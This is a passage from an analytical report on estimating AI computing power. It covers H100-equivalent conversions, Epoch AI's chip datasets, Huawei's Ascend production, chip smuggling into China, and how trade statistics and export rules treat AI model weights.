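The two Nvidia rows add up to 6.84 million modelled chips, 2% fewer than the 7 million Nvidia disclosed. In computing power, the model is about 7% below Nvidia's figures, because it has too many of the less powerful chips and too few of the more powerful ones. This comparison counts each Blackwell as 2.5 H100e, since the 100,000 Blackwells that Epoch AI estimates were at a data centre in Abilene, Texas, come to 250,000 H100e.

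### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which makes its total processing performance (TPP) 15,832. Dividing the H20's TPP by this gives its value in H100-equivalents:

2,368 ÷ 15,832 = 0.15

So the 1.06 million H20s in the worked example add only about 160,000 H100e to the world total.

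The H20's rating of 0.15 is a reasonable guide to its speed in training models, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, but it is much too low for running them. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, so its arithmetic units may be idle much of the time. Nvidia slowed the H20's arithmetic to satisfy US export rules but left it with fast memory, so it loses far less speed when running models than its rating implies.

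The H200 counts as 1 H100e despite its better memory, and comparing it with the H100 gives some idea of how much memory matters. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article by the investment firm Wing VC, says the H200 can process up to 1.9 times as much as an H100 when running a mid-sized language model. That figure is a best case from a source with no special authority, and it is for a different chip from the H20.

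Prices also suggest that an H20 is worth more than its rated speed implies. In 2024 an H20 cost around $12,200 and an H100 or H200 around $28,200, by Epoch AI's averages, so Chinese buyers paid 43% of the price for 15% of the rated speed. Their lack of alternatives must explain some of the high price, but they probably wouldn't have paid so much for a chip worth only a seventh of an H100.

When a chip's ratings conflict, its H100e value also depends on which one is used. Epoch AI counts the Siyuan 590 as 0.26 H100e, based on a reported 8-bit speed of 512 trillion operations per second, but the 16-bit rating mentioned earlier would make it 0.35.

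*AI chips*, a page collecting Epoch AI's work on the subject, lists a newer measure from November 2026, the Inference Performance Index. The index accounts for memory and for communication between chips, as well as computing power. By this index, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the 8-bit computing power of the same hardware grew 2.6-fold.

### Counting the machines

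Researchers can estimate the stock from a census of data centres, without using prices or revenue. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues searched company announcements, supercomputer rankings and records of notable AI models for systems that could train large models. A system had to use AI chips, be on a single campus and, when it began operating, have at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system. They found 501 systems dating from 2019 to early 2025 and recorded each system's owner, location, and number and type of chips.

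Pilz and colleagues compared their total with estimates of chip production and sales, and concluded that they had captured only 10% to 20% of existing capacity. Their coverage was best for well-known machines, and they found about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs. They found few of Google's TPUs because Google says little about where it installs them. A count based on sales includes a chip when its seller reports the revenue, even if the buyer never mentions it.

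The census gives locations, which the sales dataset lacks. About 75% of the computing power that Pilz and colleagues found was in the United States and 15% in China. They believe these shares are broadly representative, but this is hard to check because the census misses at least 80% of the world's capacity. If they had found Chinese systems at half the rate of all others, China's true share would be about 26%. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch AI's data on such clusters, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

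Censuses and sales counts are most useful together. The cloud company CoreWeave disclosed both its GPUs and its electrical capacity for 2023 and 2024. From these figures, Epoch AI calculated that each H100 or H200 needed 1,472 watts, including the rest of its server. For 2025, CoreWeave disclosed only its electrical capacity, which was 850 megawatts by the end of the year. Using that and Nvidia's product mix, Epoch AI estimated that CoreWeave's working fleet had about 497,000 GPUs. At typical rental prices, the fleet would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

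### One chip, three companies

In April, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) announced a second dataset, which divides the chips in the sales dataset among the companies that own them. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much computing power leading AI developers use.

Epoch AI treats the company that controls the hardware as its owner, so it assigns chips that a developer rents from a cloud company to the cloud company. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. These companies are often called hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres.

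To divide up Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI begins with the company's statements that its largest cloud customers bring in around half of its data-centre revenue. It then uses analysts' estimates of each customer's share and checks whether the results fit what Microsoft and Meta spend on equipment. It also has to allow for bulk discounts, since a buyer with lower prices gets more chips for the same money. If the hyperscalers have a share *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, then:

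chips per dollar, relative to the market average = (1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With half the market and a discount of 5% to 10%, the hyperscalers get 3% to 6% more chips than their share of revenue suggests.

A chip's user is the developer whose work runs on it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers five American developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. These developers rarely say which chips they have, so the estimates often start from a developer's electricity capacity or its spending on computing. For example, OpenAI disclosed that it used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 0.6 gigawatts a year later.

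The same chip can therefore appear under different names in each dataset:

| Chip | Sales dataset | Owner dataset | User dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell GPU in Abilene, Texas | Nvidia | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Trainium2 in New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Amazon | Anthropic |
| GPU in Colossus 1, Tennessee | Nvidia | SpaceXAI | Anthropic |
| TPU that Google's own AI lab uses | Google | Google | Google DeepMind |
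| B200 that Microsoft rents to a French developer | Nvidia | Microsoft | Not covered |

The third row is Colossus 1, a data centre that SpaceXAI built and owns. SpaceXAI develops its own models, but Epoch AI lists a competitor, Anthropic, as the data centre's user. The last row is the example chip from the start of the report, and no dataset connects it with France.

How much computing power the best-known AI companies have depends on whether one counts the chips they own or those they use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of what they used. Counting all of Google's chips would overstate DeepMind's computing power, because Google rents out many of them or uses them for services such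 as search. DeepMind probably gets slightly under half.

Broadcom planned to begin selling TPUs directly to outside customers, including Anthropic, in 2026. Until then, Epoch AI could safely assume that Google owned every TPU, but some will soon have to be counted under other owners.

### What the total leaves out

Epoch AI does not track every AI chip. The main omissions are:

- **Meta's MTIA chips.** Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands", but most are probably older versions with a small fraction of an H100's power.
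- **Microsoft's Maia chips.** Microsoft has deployed some, but has published little about them.
- **Intel's Gaudi chips.** Intel forecast sales of 200,000 to 250,000 for 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper. It later wrote off $361 million of inventory and probably sold far fewer.
- **Start-ups' chips.** Groq told investors to expect $500 million of revenue in 2025, which is about 0.25% of what Nvidia earns from data centres.

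Epoch AI thinks the omitted chips provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, partly because, it argues, a company as large as AMD or Amazon's chip business would have attracted more attention. It admits that its research on most of the companies behind these chips was shallow. If the omitted chips provided the full 10%, the total at the end of 2025 would be about 22 million H100e instead of 20 million. The estimate also excludes gaming GPUs, though some people use them for small AI projects.

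Epoch AI's dataset starts in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for most of the others. Leaving out older chips makes the total too low, while never removing failed or retired chips makes it too high. Neither error is likely to be large while sales are growing so quickly, since chips sold in 2025 alone make up more than half of the total.

Timing makes a bigger difference. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers a chip to its direct customer, often a server maker, and the chip may not start operating for months. Epoch AI assumes a delay of one quarter, which reduces the total from 20 million H100e sold to 16 million in operation. Neither number includes chips that Nvidia has made but not yet delivered. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's inventory was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, or about 30% of its recent quarterly sales.

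The 20 million figure is already well out of date. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate held through 2026, the year's sales would exceed 25 million H100e and the total would pass 45 million by the end of December. This is an extrapolation, but growth appears to have continued. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, equivalent to 2 million H100e and twice the computing power of the quarter before, according to Epoch AI.

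### Errors in the total and errors in its division

Suppose the world has 20 million H100e and one country has 2 million of them, or 10%. If researchers wrongly placed another 500,000 of that country's H100e in a different country, correcting the mistake raises its share to 12.5% and leaves the world total unchanged. If the country instead made 500,000 that nobody counted, including them raises the world total to 20.5 million and the country's share to 12.2%.

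A diverted Nvidia chip is an error of placement, because Nvidia has already reported the revenue. A home-made chip missing from the analysts' estimates is an error in the total as well. Other errors affect the two figures in different ways:

| Error | World total | Division among countries |
|---|---|---|
| Price of Nvidia chips set too high | Too low | Shares too low for countries that rely most on Nvidia |
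| Meta's chips left out | Too low | Share too low wherever Meta installs them |
| Retired chips still counted | Too high | Shares too high for countries that bought early |
| H20s undervalued for running models | Too low for that use | China's share too low |
| Chip assigned to its owner's country, not its location | No effect | Depends on which share is wanted |

The last row reflects a choice of counting rule as much as an error. In the owner dataset, "China" means companies based in mainland China. Chips in an American company's data centre in Malaysia would count toward that company, and a Chinese developer that rented them would not appear. Epoch AI says the dataset does not cover where chips are located.

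Since October 2026, Epoch AI has published a separate estimate by location, based on customs records and domestic production. It estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Customs codes are better suited to estimating each country's share than to counting chips, because an error that affects every country's imports by the same proportion cancels out.

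The American share is close to the 75% in the census by Pilz and colleagues, which is reassuring because the two methods have little in common. The Chinese shares, 10% and 15%, differ more in relative terms. They cover different periods, and both rely on data that are weakest for China.

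## Which of China's AI chips do published counts miss?

Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei made in 2025 differ by a factor of four. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the US Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House subcommittee that Huawei's "production capacity" for Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000", as quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced about 800,000.

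Most outside analysts' estimates are much closer to Epoch AI's. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, gives the most detailed figures. Epoch AI also cites Bernstein and Bloomberg, and TrendForce reports the Wall Street Journal's number.

| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Not given | Not given | 200,000 or fewer |
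| Bloomberg | Not given | 300,000 | Not given |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| Wall Street Journal | Not given | Not given | Over 800,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 |

Computing power depends on the mix of chips as well as the total, because a 910C, which joins two dies in one package, is more than twice as fast as a 910B. Bernstein's total is only 13% below that of Patel and colleagues, but at Epoch AI's conversion rates it is equivalent to about 390,000 H100s (H100e), compared with 550,000 for theirs. Epoch AI's own estimate is 530,000 H100e, with an interval from 450,000 to 620,000. Bernstein's figure falls below that interval because Epoch AI puts more trust in SemiAnalysis, so the analysts disagree more than the interval suggests.

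Epoch AI suggests that the official figure may cover only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. If so, both numbers could be right, because much of the silicon in Huawei's chips came from Taiwan.

### The dies that Sophgo ordered

In October 2024 TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to analyse them, found a TSMC die inside Huawei's Ascend processors. US export controls had barred Huawei from obtaining such dies since 2020. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote in a letter to Kessler that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered roughly $500 million of wafers from TSMC as if for its own products and diverted them to Huawei. TSMC made the dies as a contract manufacturer, with the real customer concealed, and had no licence to make and sell the design itself.

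SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* puts the number at 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports a lower figure of more than 2 million from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which attributes it to government sources.

Members of Congress have given numbers that seem to support the higher estimate, but these are probably not independent counts. An earlier letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) mentions nearly three million chips, and Representative Bill Huizenga spoke of parts for the equivalent of 1.5 million top Huawei chips (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*). The 2026 letter cites SemiAnalysis for its account of the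 case, and 1.5 million is about half of 2.9 million.

Huawei also needed high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to turn the dies into working chips. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in December 2024, in the weeks between the announcement of a US ban and the date when companies had to comply. The two stockpiles were nearly the same size when measured in 910Cs:

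2.9 million dies ÷ 2 per chip = 1.45 million chips

13 million memory stacks ÷ 8 per chip = 1.6 million chips

So there was enough memory for the TSMC dies, but little left for the dies that Huawei bought from the Chinese foundry SMIC. Packaging also destroys some chips. CSIS's industry sources said about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, which would reduce the 1.45 million to 1.1 million.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs in 2024 and 2025. Those chips contain about 1.9 million dies. If a quarter of all packages failed, Huawei would have used about 2.5 million dies, fewer than SemiAnalysis thinks it got from TSMC, so the TSMC stockpile could have supplied every Ascend chip made in those two years. Huizenga said it was unclear whether Huawei had made any AI chips without the stockpile. If CSIS's number is more accurate, SMIC probably made some of the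 dies.

### What the official figure might have covered

Under the strictest reading of Epoch AI's suggestion, both the dies and the memory would have to be Chinese. Hardly any Ascends would qualify for 2025. Epoch AI finds that even at the start of 2026, China's main memory maker, CXMT, produced too little HBM for hundreds of thousands of them. This reading seems unlikely, because "at or below 200,000" would be an odd way to describe a number near zero.

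A looser reading would include any chip with a Chinese die, whatever its memory. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC would make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, though most of those dies would have had to wait for memory. They call the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark".

Kessler's phrase "production capacity" is the best support for Epoch AI's suggestion, because it fits new factory output better than chips assembled from a stockpile. But his quoted answer doesn't mention where the dies came from, and neither does the summary of the exchange in Nimitz Tech's *Hearing 6-12-25* (2025). He may instead have had a low forecast. Without a statement from the Commerce Department on what it counted, Epoch AI's explanation is a conjecture.

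Huawei's 2026 chips are likely to use far more Chinese-made parts. Epoch AI's median forecast is 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100e. About 990,000 of the chips would use Chinese memory, and most of those would probably have SMIC dies. The other 510,000 would depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or obtained in breach of export controls. Patel and colleagues had expected production to collapse in 2026 because there would be enough Chinese HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Huawei seems to have avoided this partly by designing the Ascend 950PR, a new chip that appears to use a slower, more plentiful kind of memory.

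### One Ascend under four rules

A 910C with two TSMC dies gets a different entry under each counting rule:

| Rule | Entry |
|---|---|
| Designer | One Huawei chip |
| Place of fabrication | Two Taiwanese dies |
| Customs record | Integrated circuits of Taiwanese origin |
| Made wholly in China | Nothing |

Epoch AI's sales dataset includes the chip in Huawei's total. Counting the TSMC-made chips under Taiwan instead would remove most, and perhaps all, of Huawei's output for 2024 and 2025.

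Customs records would be of little use for counting these chips. At $500 million for 2.9 million dies, the two imported dies in a 910C cost about $340. They would have entered China as integrated circuits, with Sophgo as the buyer, and the finished chip would not appear in customs records if Huawei had it packaged and sold it in China. SIPRI's rule for weapons would exclude the dies, because Huawei obtained them without authorisation.

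### Finished chips that reach China illegally

Nvidia's chips also reach China in breach of US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate covers chips and servers physically moved into China. It doesn't include TSMC's dies, whose contribution could be just as large, since Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 add up to 710,000 H100e.

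The 660,000 combines two lines of evidence, one from outside China and one from inside. Outside China, Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025. They cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power:

- US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, which Epoch AI converts to 141,000 H100e.
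- Press reports say that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 GPUs, while Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI counts the other 50,000 as 111,000 H100e but allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

Most of the allegations remain unproven in court, and other shipments have presumably escaped notice. Epoch AI corrects for both in a simulation. A simplified version shows which assumption matters most. Suppose that three-quarters of the Supermicro chips reached China, along with half of the Megaspeed chips and all of the 30,000 H100e in smaller cases, and that 80% of this reporting is accurate:

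(106,000 + 56,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 = about 153,000 H100e

If investigators and journalists detect a quarter of all such shipments, the true total is four times as large, or about 610,000. Epoch AI's simulation gives a median of 530,000, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. In the simpler calculation, changing the detection rate alone gives a total of 190,000 at 80% and 1.5 million at 10%, a range that covers nearly the whole interval. There are no direct data on the detection rate. Epoch AI chose it partly based on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud.

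Epoch AI estimates how many sellers inside China trade in restricted chips and multiplies that by the number of chips each one sells. Its ranges for 2024 are 38 to 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who don't use the open market. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The combined interval is narrower than either of these, which is justified only if the errors in the two lines of evidence are independent. Epoch AI says that some of the same chips probably appear in both. For example, Supermicro servers appear in both the press reports on the Chinese market and the indictment.

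### How the estimates compare

Two earlier estimates are lower. The first is from a 2025 paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. Their range for 2024 is 10,000 to several hundred thousand smuggled chips, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), and their median is about 140,000. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, then extended the estimate to 2025. The table gives medians in H100e.

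| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total and 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | Not covered | Not covered |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The top two rows use the same count of chips for 2024. ChinaTalk treats every chip as an H100, whereas Epoch AI's conversion to 103,000 uses the CNAS assumption that about a third were older, slower A100s. Epoch AI's total is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips diverted in 2025 were Blackwells.

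The similarity of the three estimates is weak evidence that they are right, because they share a source. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its market model from the same CNAS paper. That paper relied partly on 132 online listings, and it calls this data "patchy and likely unreliable" (CNAS, 2025). A single new case can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro indictment.

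The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of restricted chips had reached China in three months of 2025. Nvidia replied that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. That is hard to reconcile with the indictments, though Nvidia is right that none of the totals comes from direct observation.

Trade statistics can also show signs of smuggled chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $50,000 per GPU, the $3.2 billion difference would buy 64,000 Blackwells, or about 160,000 H100e. Epoch AI calls the gap consistent with smuggling, but the gap doesn't prove it. Some of the servers may have contained no AI chips. China may also have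 recorded servers by their Malaysian origin, while Malaysia recorded them as exports to the country they went to first.

### Chips that Chinese firms use abroad

A Chinese company can use advanced chips without bringing them into China. It can have a data centre built abroad, through a subsidiary or a partner, or rent computing time from a foreign cloud company. In April 2026 Epoch AI described renting as generally permitted under US rules, subject to restrictions on particular uses and customers. (Guidance from May 2026 deals with companies headquartered in China that obtain chips elsewhere.)

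ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms could use about 1.03 million H100e in this way, with an interval from 600,000 to 1.8 million. It added up ranges for known projects, then multiplied the total by a factor to account for projects it hadn't found. The largest uncertainty among the known projects is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the American cloud company Oracle. Alibaba and Tencent also have projects in Southeast Asia.

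ChinaTalk calls this part of its work "the mother of all uncertainties". It asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms, and none would say. The estimate also doesn't separate chips owned by Chinese subsidiaries from chips rented by Chinese firms, so it can't be used to count chips by owner.

According to ChinaTalk, the distance makes these chips unsuitable for large training runs. That seems doubtful, because chips that train a model together mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre. One reader of the article replied that China's rules on sending user data abroad are probably the bigger obstacle.

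### China's compute under three definitions

ChinaTalk's figures run to roughly the end of 2025 and allow a comparison of three ways to define "China's compute":

| Definition | H100e | Overlaps | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by Chinese designers | 904,000 | Includes chips with TSMC dies, which belong to Taiwan by place of fabrication | Smallest designers |
| Located in China | 1.8 million | Includes the 904,000, and foreign chips already in Nvidia's and AMD's sales | Diverted chips that the model misses |
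| Used by Chinese firms | 2.8 million | Includes the 1.8 million, and rented chips that also count toward foreign cloud companies | Undiscovered rentals |

These come to 4.5%, 9% and 14% of a world total of about 20 million H100e. Each row includes the one above it, so adding the rows would count Huawei's chips three times.

Epoch AI's sales dataset covers only two Chinese companies, Huawei and Cambricon. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese designers have made 904,000 H100e in total, with an interval of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of these and Cambricon for 44,000, so Epoch's dataset misses about 160,000. That is 18% of the Chinese total but less than 1% of the world's computing power. The largest omission is Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, with 70,500.

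ChinaTalk estimates the chips located in China by adding 460,000 H100e of legal imports and its estimate of 452,000 H100e of diverted chips to the total for Chinese-designed chips. It implicitly assumes that Chinese designers export nothing, which is close to Kessler's view that most or all of Huawei's chips would stay in China. Nearly half of the legally imported H100e comes from 1.5 million H20s, whose H100e rating greatly understates how well they run models. Using Epoch AI's higher median for diverted chips would raise the total located in China from 1.8 million to 2 million H100e.

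The same reader pointed ChinaTalk to a possible rough check, a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.) That equals about 1.6 million H100e if the figure refers to 16-bit operations, not far from ChinaTalk's 1.8 million. If it refers to 8-bit operations, the total is only 800,000 H100e, less than ChinaTalk's count of Chinese-designed chips alone.

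Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, estimated China's compute from what its companies need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. This count by use is the least certain, with an interval from 1.8 to 4.8 million. The two authors compared their estimates only after finishing. ChinaTalk claims only that the order of magnitude is right, and some of the agreement may be luck because the ranges are so wide.

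All of these totals predate the newest legal source of chips. In January 2026 the United States began to allow case-by-case exports of Nvidia's H200 to China. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the rule could permit up to a million H200s. That many would raise the amount located in China by more than half. At a hearing in July, Kessler gave the first official confirmation that shipments had begun, according to Legis1.

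IFP says the largest possible volume of H200 exports, a million H100e, would be about four times what China could make for itself in 2026. That implies domestic production of around 250,000 H100e. Epoch AI later forecast that Huawei alone would make 880,000 H100e that year. If Epoch AI is right, the maximum H200 exports would only slightly exceed Huawei's output.

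## How are copies of AI models counted when they are licensed or run abroad?

The chips that Chinese firms rent in Malaysia are hard to attribute, but someone had to make, ship and install each one. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a file consisting mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's answers. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Anyone who has the file can copy it for almost nothing and send it abroad without going through customs.

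Trade statisticians record what people pay for copies of a model, not how many copies there are. A stored copy uses no chips or computing power until someone runs it, so the number of copies is a poor measure of how much people use the model.

### Four ways to supply a model abroad

The new manuals for trade and national accounts, BPM7 and the 2025 SNA, are the first to cover AI explicitly. The IMF's draft *BPM7 Chapter 16*, which also serves as the SNA's chapter on digitalisation, classifies an AI system as a special type of software, even if it includes data and hardware. The draft encourages countries to show AI separately within their figures for software assets. Equipment with a built-in model is still classified as equipment, so a model inside a traded robot is counted as part of the robot.

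#### A foreign company pays to host the weights

The IMF's *Chapter 11 Services Account*, another BPM7 draft, counts a licence to use software as trade in computer services, and a licence to reproduce or distribute it as a charge for the use of intellectual property. A French bank that runs an American developer's model on French servers for its own staff needs only the first kind of licence, while a phone maker that installs the model on every phone it sells needs the second.

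A cloud company that hosts the model for paying customers is harder to classify. It copies the weights onto many servers, but its customers never receive a copy. The draft's examples don't cover this case. The United States exports $10 million of services under either classification, so the choice doesn't affect the trade balance.

The contract can also affect when the payment is recorded. If the French company pays $30 million for three years under a contract it can't cancel, and the developer has nothing further to do, the whole sum counts as a sale at the start. Otherwise, statisticians should spread it over the three years. In both cases, the number of copies wouldn't affect the entry.

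#### A foreign user pays for access over the internet

The developer keeps the weights and charges the user for answers. The IMF draft classifies chatbots and other AI systems as computer services, along with cloud computing. If a French user pays an American developer $20 a month, the United States exports $20 of services to France each month.

The computing may take place in a third country. If the developer rents the chips from an Irish cloud company for $8, the United States also imports $8 of services from Ireland. Cloud companies can move work between servers and even between data centres, so it is hard to establish where the computing takes place. According to the IMF draft, spending should be easier to track.

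Under the same draft, a customer who rents a dedicated server on a long-term contract counts as its economic owner if the customer bears the operating risk. A Chinese developer could therefore be the economic owner of a server in Malaysia that Epoch AI's owner dataset assigns to a cloud company.

#### A firm supplies its own foreign affiliate

An American developer might send its model's weights to an Irish subsidiary that serves European customers. If the subsidiary pays for a licence, the payment counts as an American export. If it pays nothing, there is no transaction to observe. The profit can still reach the American accounts as income from a foreign investment, but such income isn't part of GDP. A similar gap arises with factoryless goods producers such as Nvidia, which give their contractors a design without charging for it.

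The subsidiary may also own the model. The IMF draft says, in a passage on open-source software, that a multinational's headquarters or a foreign affiliate may acquire full ownership of a program by funding its development. If the same reasoning applies to closed models, and the Irish subsidiary funds a model built in California, later licence fees from France would count as Irish exports. The United States would record an export of the development work to Ireland.

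#### Anyone downloads the weights free

Some developers publish the weights of their models for anyone to download. The IMF draft's closest guidance for these open-weight models concerns open-source software. Under that guidance, the developer's country records an investment equal to the cost of producing the software, mainly salaries. Downloads by foreigners add nothing further to the accounts, however many there are.

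The developer of a free model may still earn money from it, for example by selling training and support, and foreign sales of those services count as exports. If a French company rents servers from a German cloud company to run the model, the rental is recorded as trade between France and Germany, and the developer's country doesn't appear in the record.

| Case | Trade record | What is missing |
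|---|---|---|
| Licence to host weights | Computer services or charges for intellectual property | Number of copies |
| Paid online access | Computer services | Where the model ran, if the seller doesn't know or report it |
| Supply to an affiliate | Services, if the affiliate pays | The whole transfer, if it doesn't |
| Free download | None | The whole transfer |

Free online access also leaves no separate record. The IMF draft treats a free basic version as a way of selling the paid one, whose price covers the cost of both. A foreign user who never upgrades therefore adds nothing to recorded trade, even though the developer's chips process that user's requests.

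Even a recorded sale is hard to identify as AI, because it is grouped with other computer services. The UN Statistics Division's *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation* records an objection that the draft's section on AI did not explain AI services. The proposed remedy was to mention "artificial intelligence computing services" in the paragraph on cloud computing, which would not give them a separate line.

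### What compute statistics count

Researchers who track computing power usually record each training run once, with an estimate of the operations it took. Copying the finished model doesn't add to that total. Hardware counts already include the chips that run the copies, whether or not anyone knows which model those chips run.

Epoch AI's user dataset, which covers research, training and inference together, comes closest to measuring use. But it tracks developers, so it leaves out a French bank that runs an open American model on its own chips. A complete count of hardware in France should include the bank's chips, but it would not link them to the American developer.

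Better documentation could supply some of these connections. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) looked for them in the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, as of early May 2026. The researchers searched each model's description page and any linked research paper or code repository for signs of the chips used in training. A strong sign, such as a reference to Nvidia's CUDA software, could be enough on its own. A language model judged weaker signs.

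They found signs of Nvidia hardware for 1,581 of 3,876 models, or 41%. More than 40% had no recoverable sign of any training chip, so less than a fifth had signs of only other companies' chips. Among the notable labs, only Zhipu AI disclosed in its training documents that it used Huawei's Ascend chips. Press reports say that DeepSeek has also trained on Ascends, but its model descriptions and technical reports don't mention this.

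The Nvidia figure may be too high. A description page often explains how to run a model on an Nvidia GPU, and a mention of CUDA in those instructions doesn't show how the developer trained the model. Some of the other signs on the list have the same problem, including Inferentia, an Amazon chip for running models, and OpenVINO, Intel software for running them. If the classifier mistook some of these mentions for evidence about training, the true share of models with no disclosure is higher than reported.

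The audit also shows that a list of popular models is a poor guide to how many copies exist. Ríos and colleagues used download counts only to choose which models to examine. One download can lead to thousands of copies inside a company, while an automated system may download the same file every day. The audit found that the hardware used to run the models was as poorly documented as the hardware used to train them.

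### Two legal rules based on training compute

Regulators have also avoided counting copies. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), issued in January and later rescinded, used training compute to decide which model weights to control. Its initial threshold was widely reported as 10²⁶ operations, with an exemption for openly published weights.

For models above the threshold, the rule was about where the weights were and who held them. It could apply even to a model that no American had worked on. If a Brazilian company had trained one in Brazil on chips subject to US controls, the weights would have come under US export law, as would any fine-tuned version (one trained further for a particular purpose) or quantised version (one with its weights stored in fewer bits).

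The rule gave certain data-centre operators standing permission to receive chips, with conditions that also covered model weights. These operators could store controlled weights in a group of listed countries. They could also store them in most other countries, but not China, if the site met security requirements and was owned or operated by a company headquartered in a listed country. The rule did not prohibit selling foreigners access to a model over the internet, so a user who was barred from receiving the weights could still use the model.

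The operators also needed special permission to fine-tune a controlled model outside the listed countries, or for customers headquartered outside them, if the fine-tuning took more than 25% as many operations as training the original model.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI use a similar ratio to help decide who is a model's "provider", the company with legal duties under the EU's AI Act. As lawyers usually summarise the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than one-third of the original's training compute. This threshold is indicative, so it doesn't settle every case. According to the same summaries, a model's own total includes all the computing that contributes to its abilities, such as the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data.

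Suppose a developer used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train the original. The American limit would be 3 × 10²⁵ operations and the European threshold 4 × 10²⁵:

| Operations used to modify the model | Share of the original | US rule, where the limit applied | EU criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10²⁵ | 8% | Allowed | Modifier not a new provider |
| 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 29% | Special permission needed | Modifier not a new provider |
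| 5 × 10²⁵ | 42% | Special permission needed | Modifier becomes a provider |

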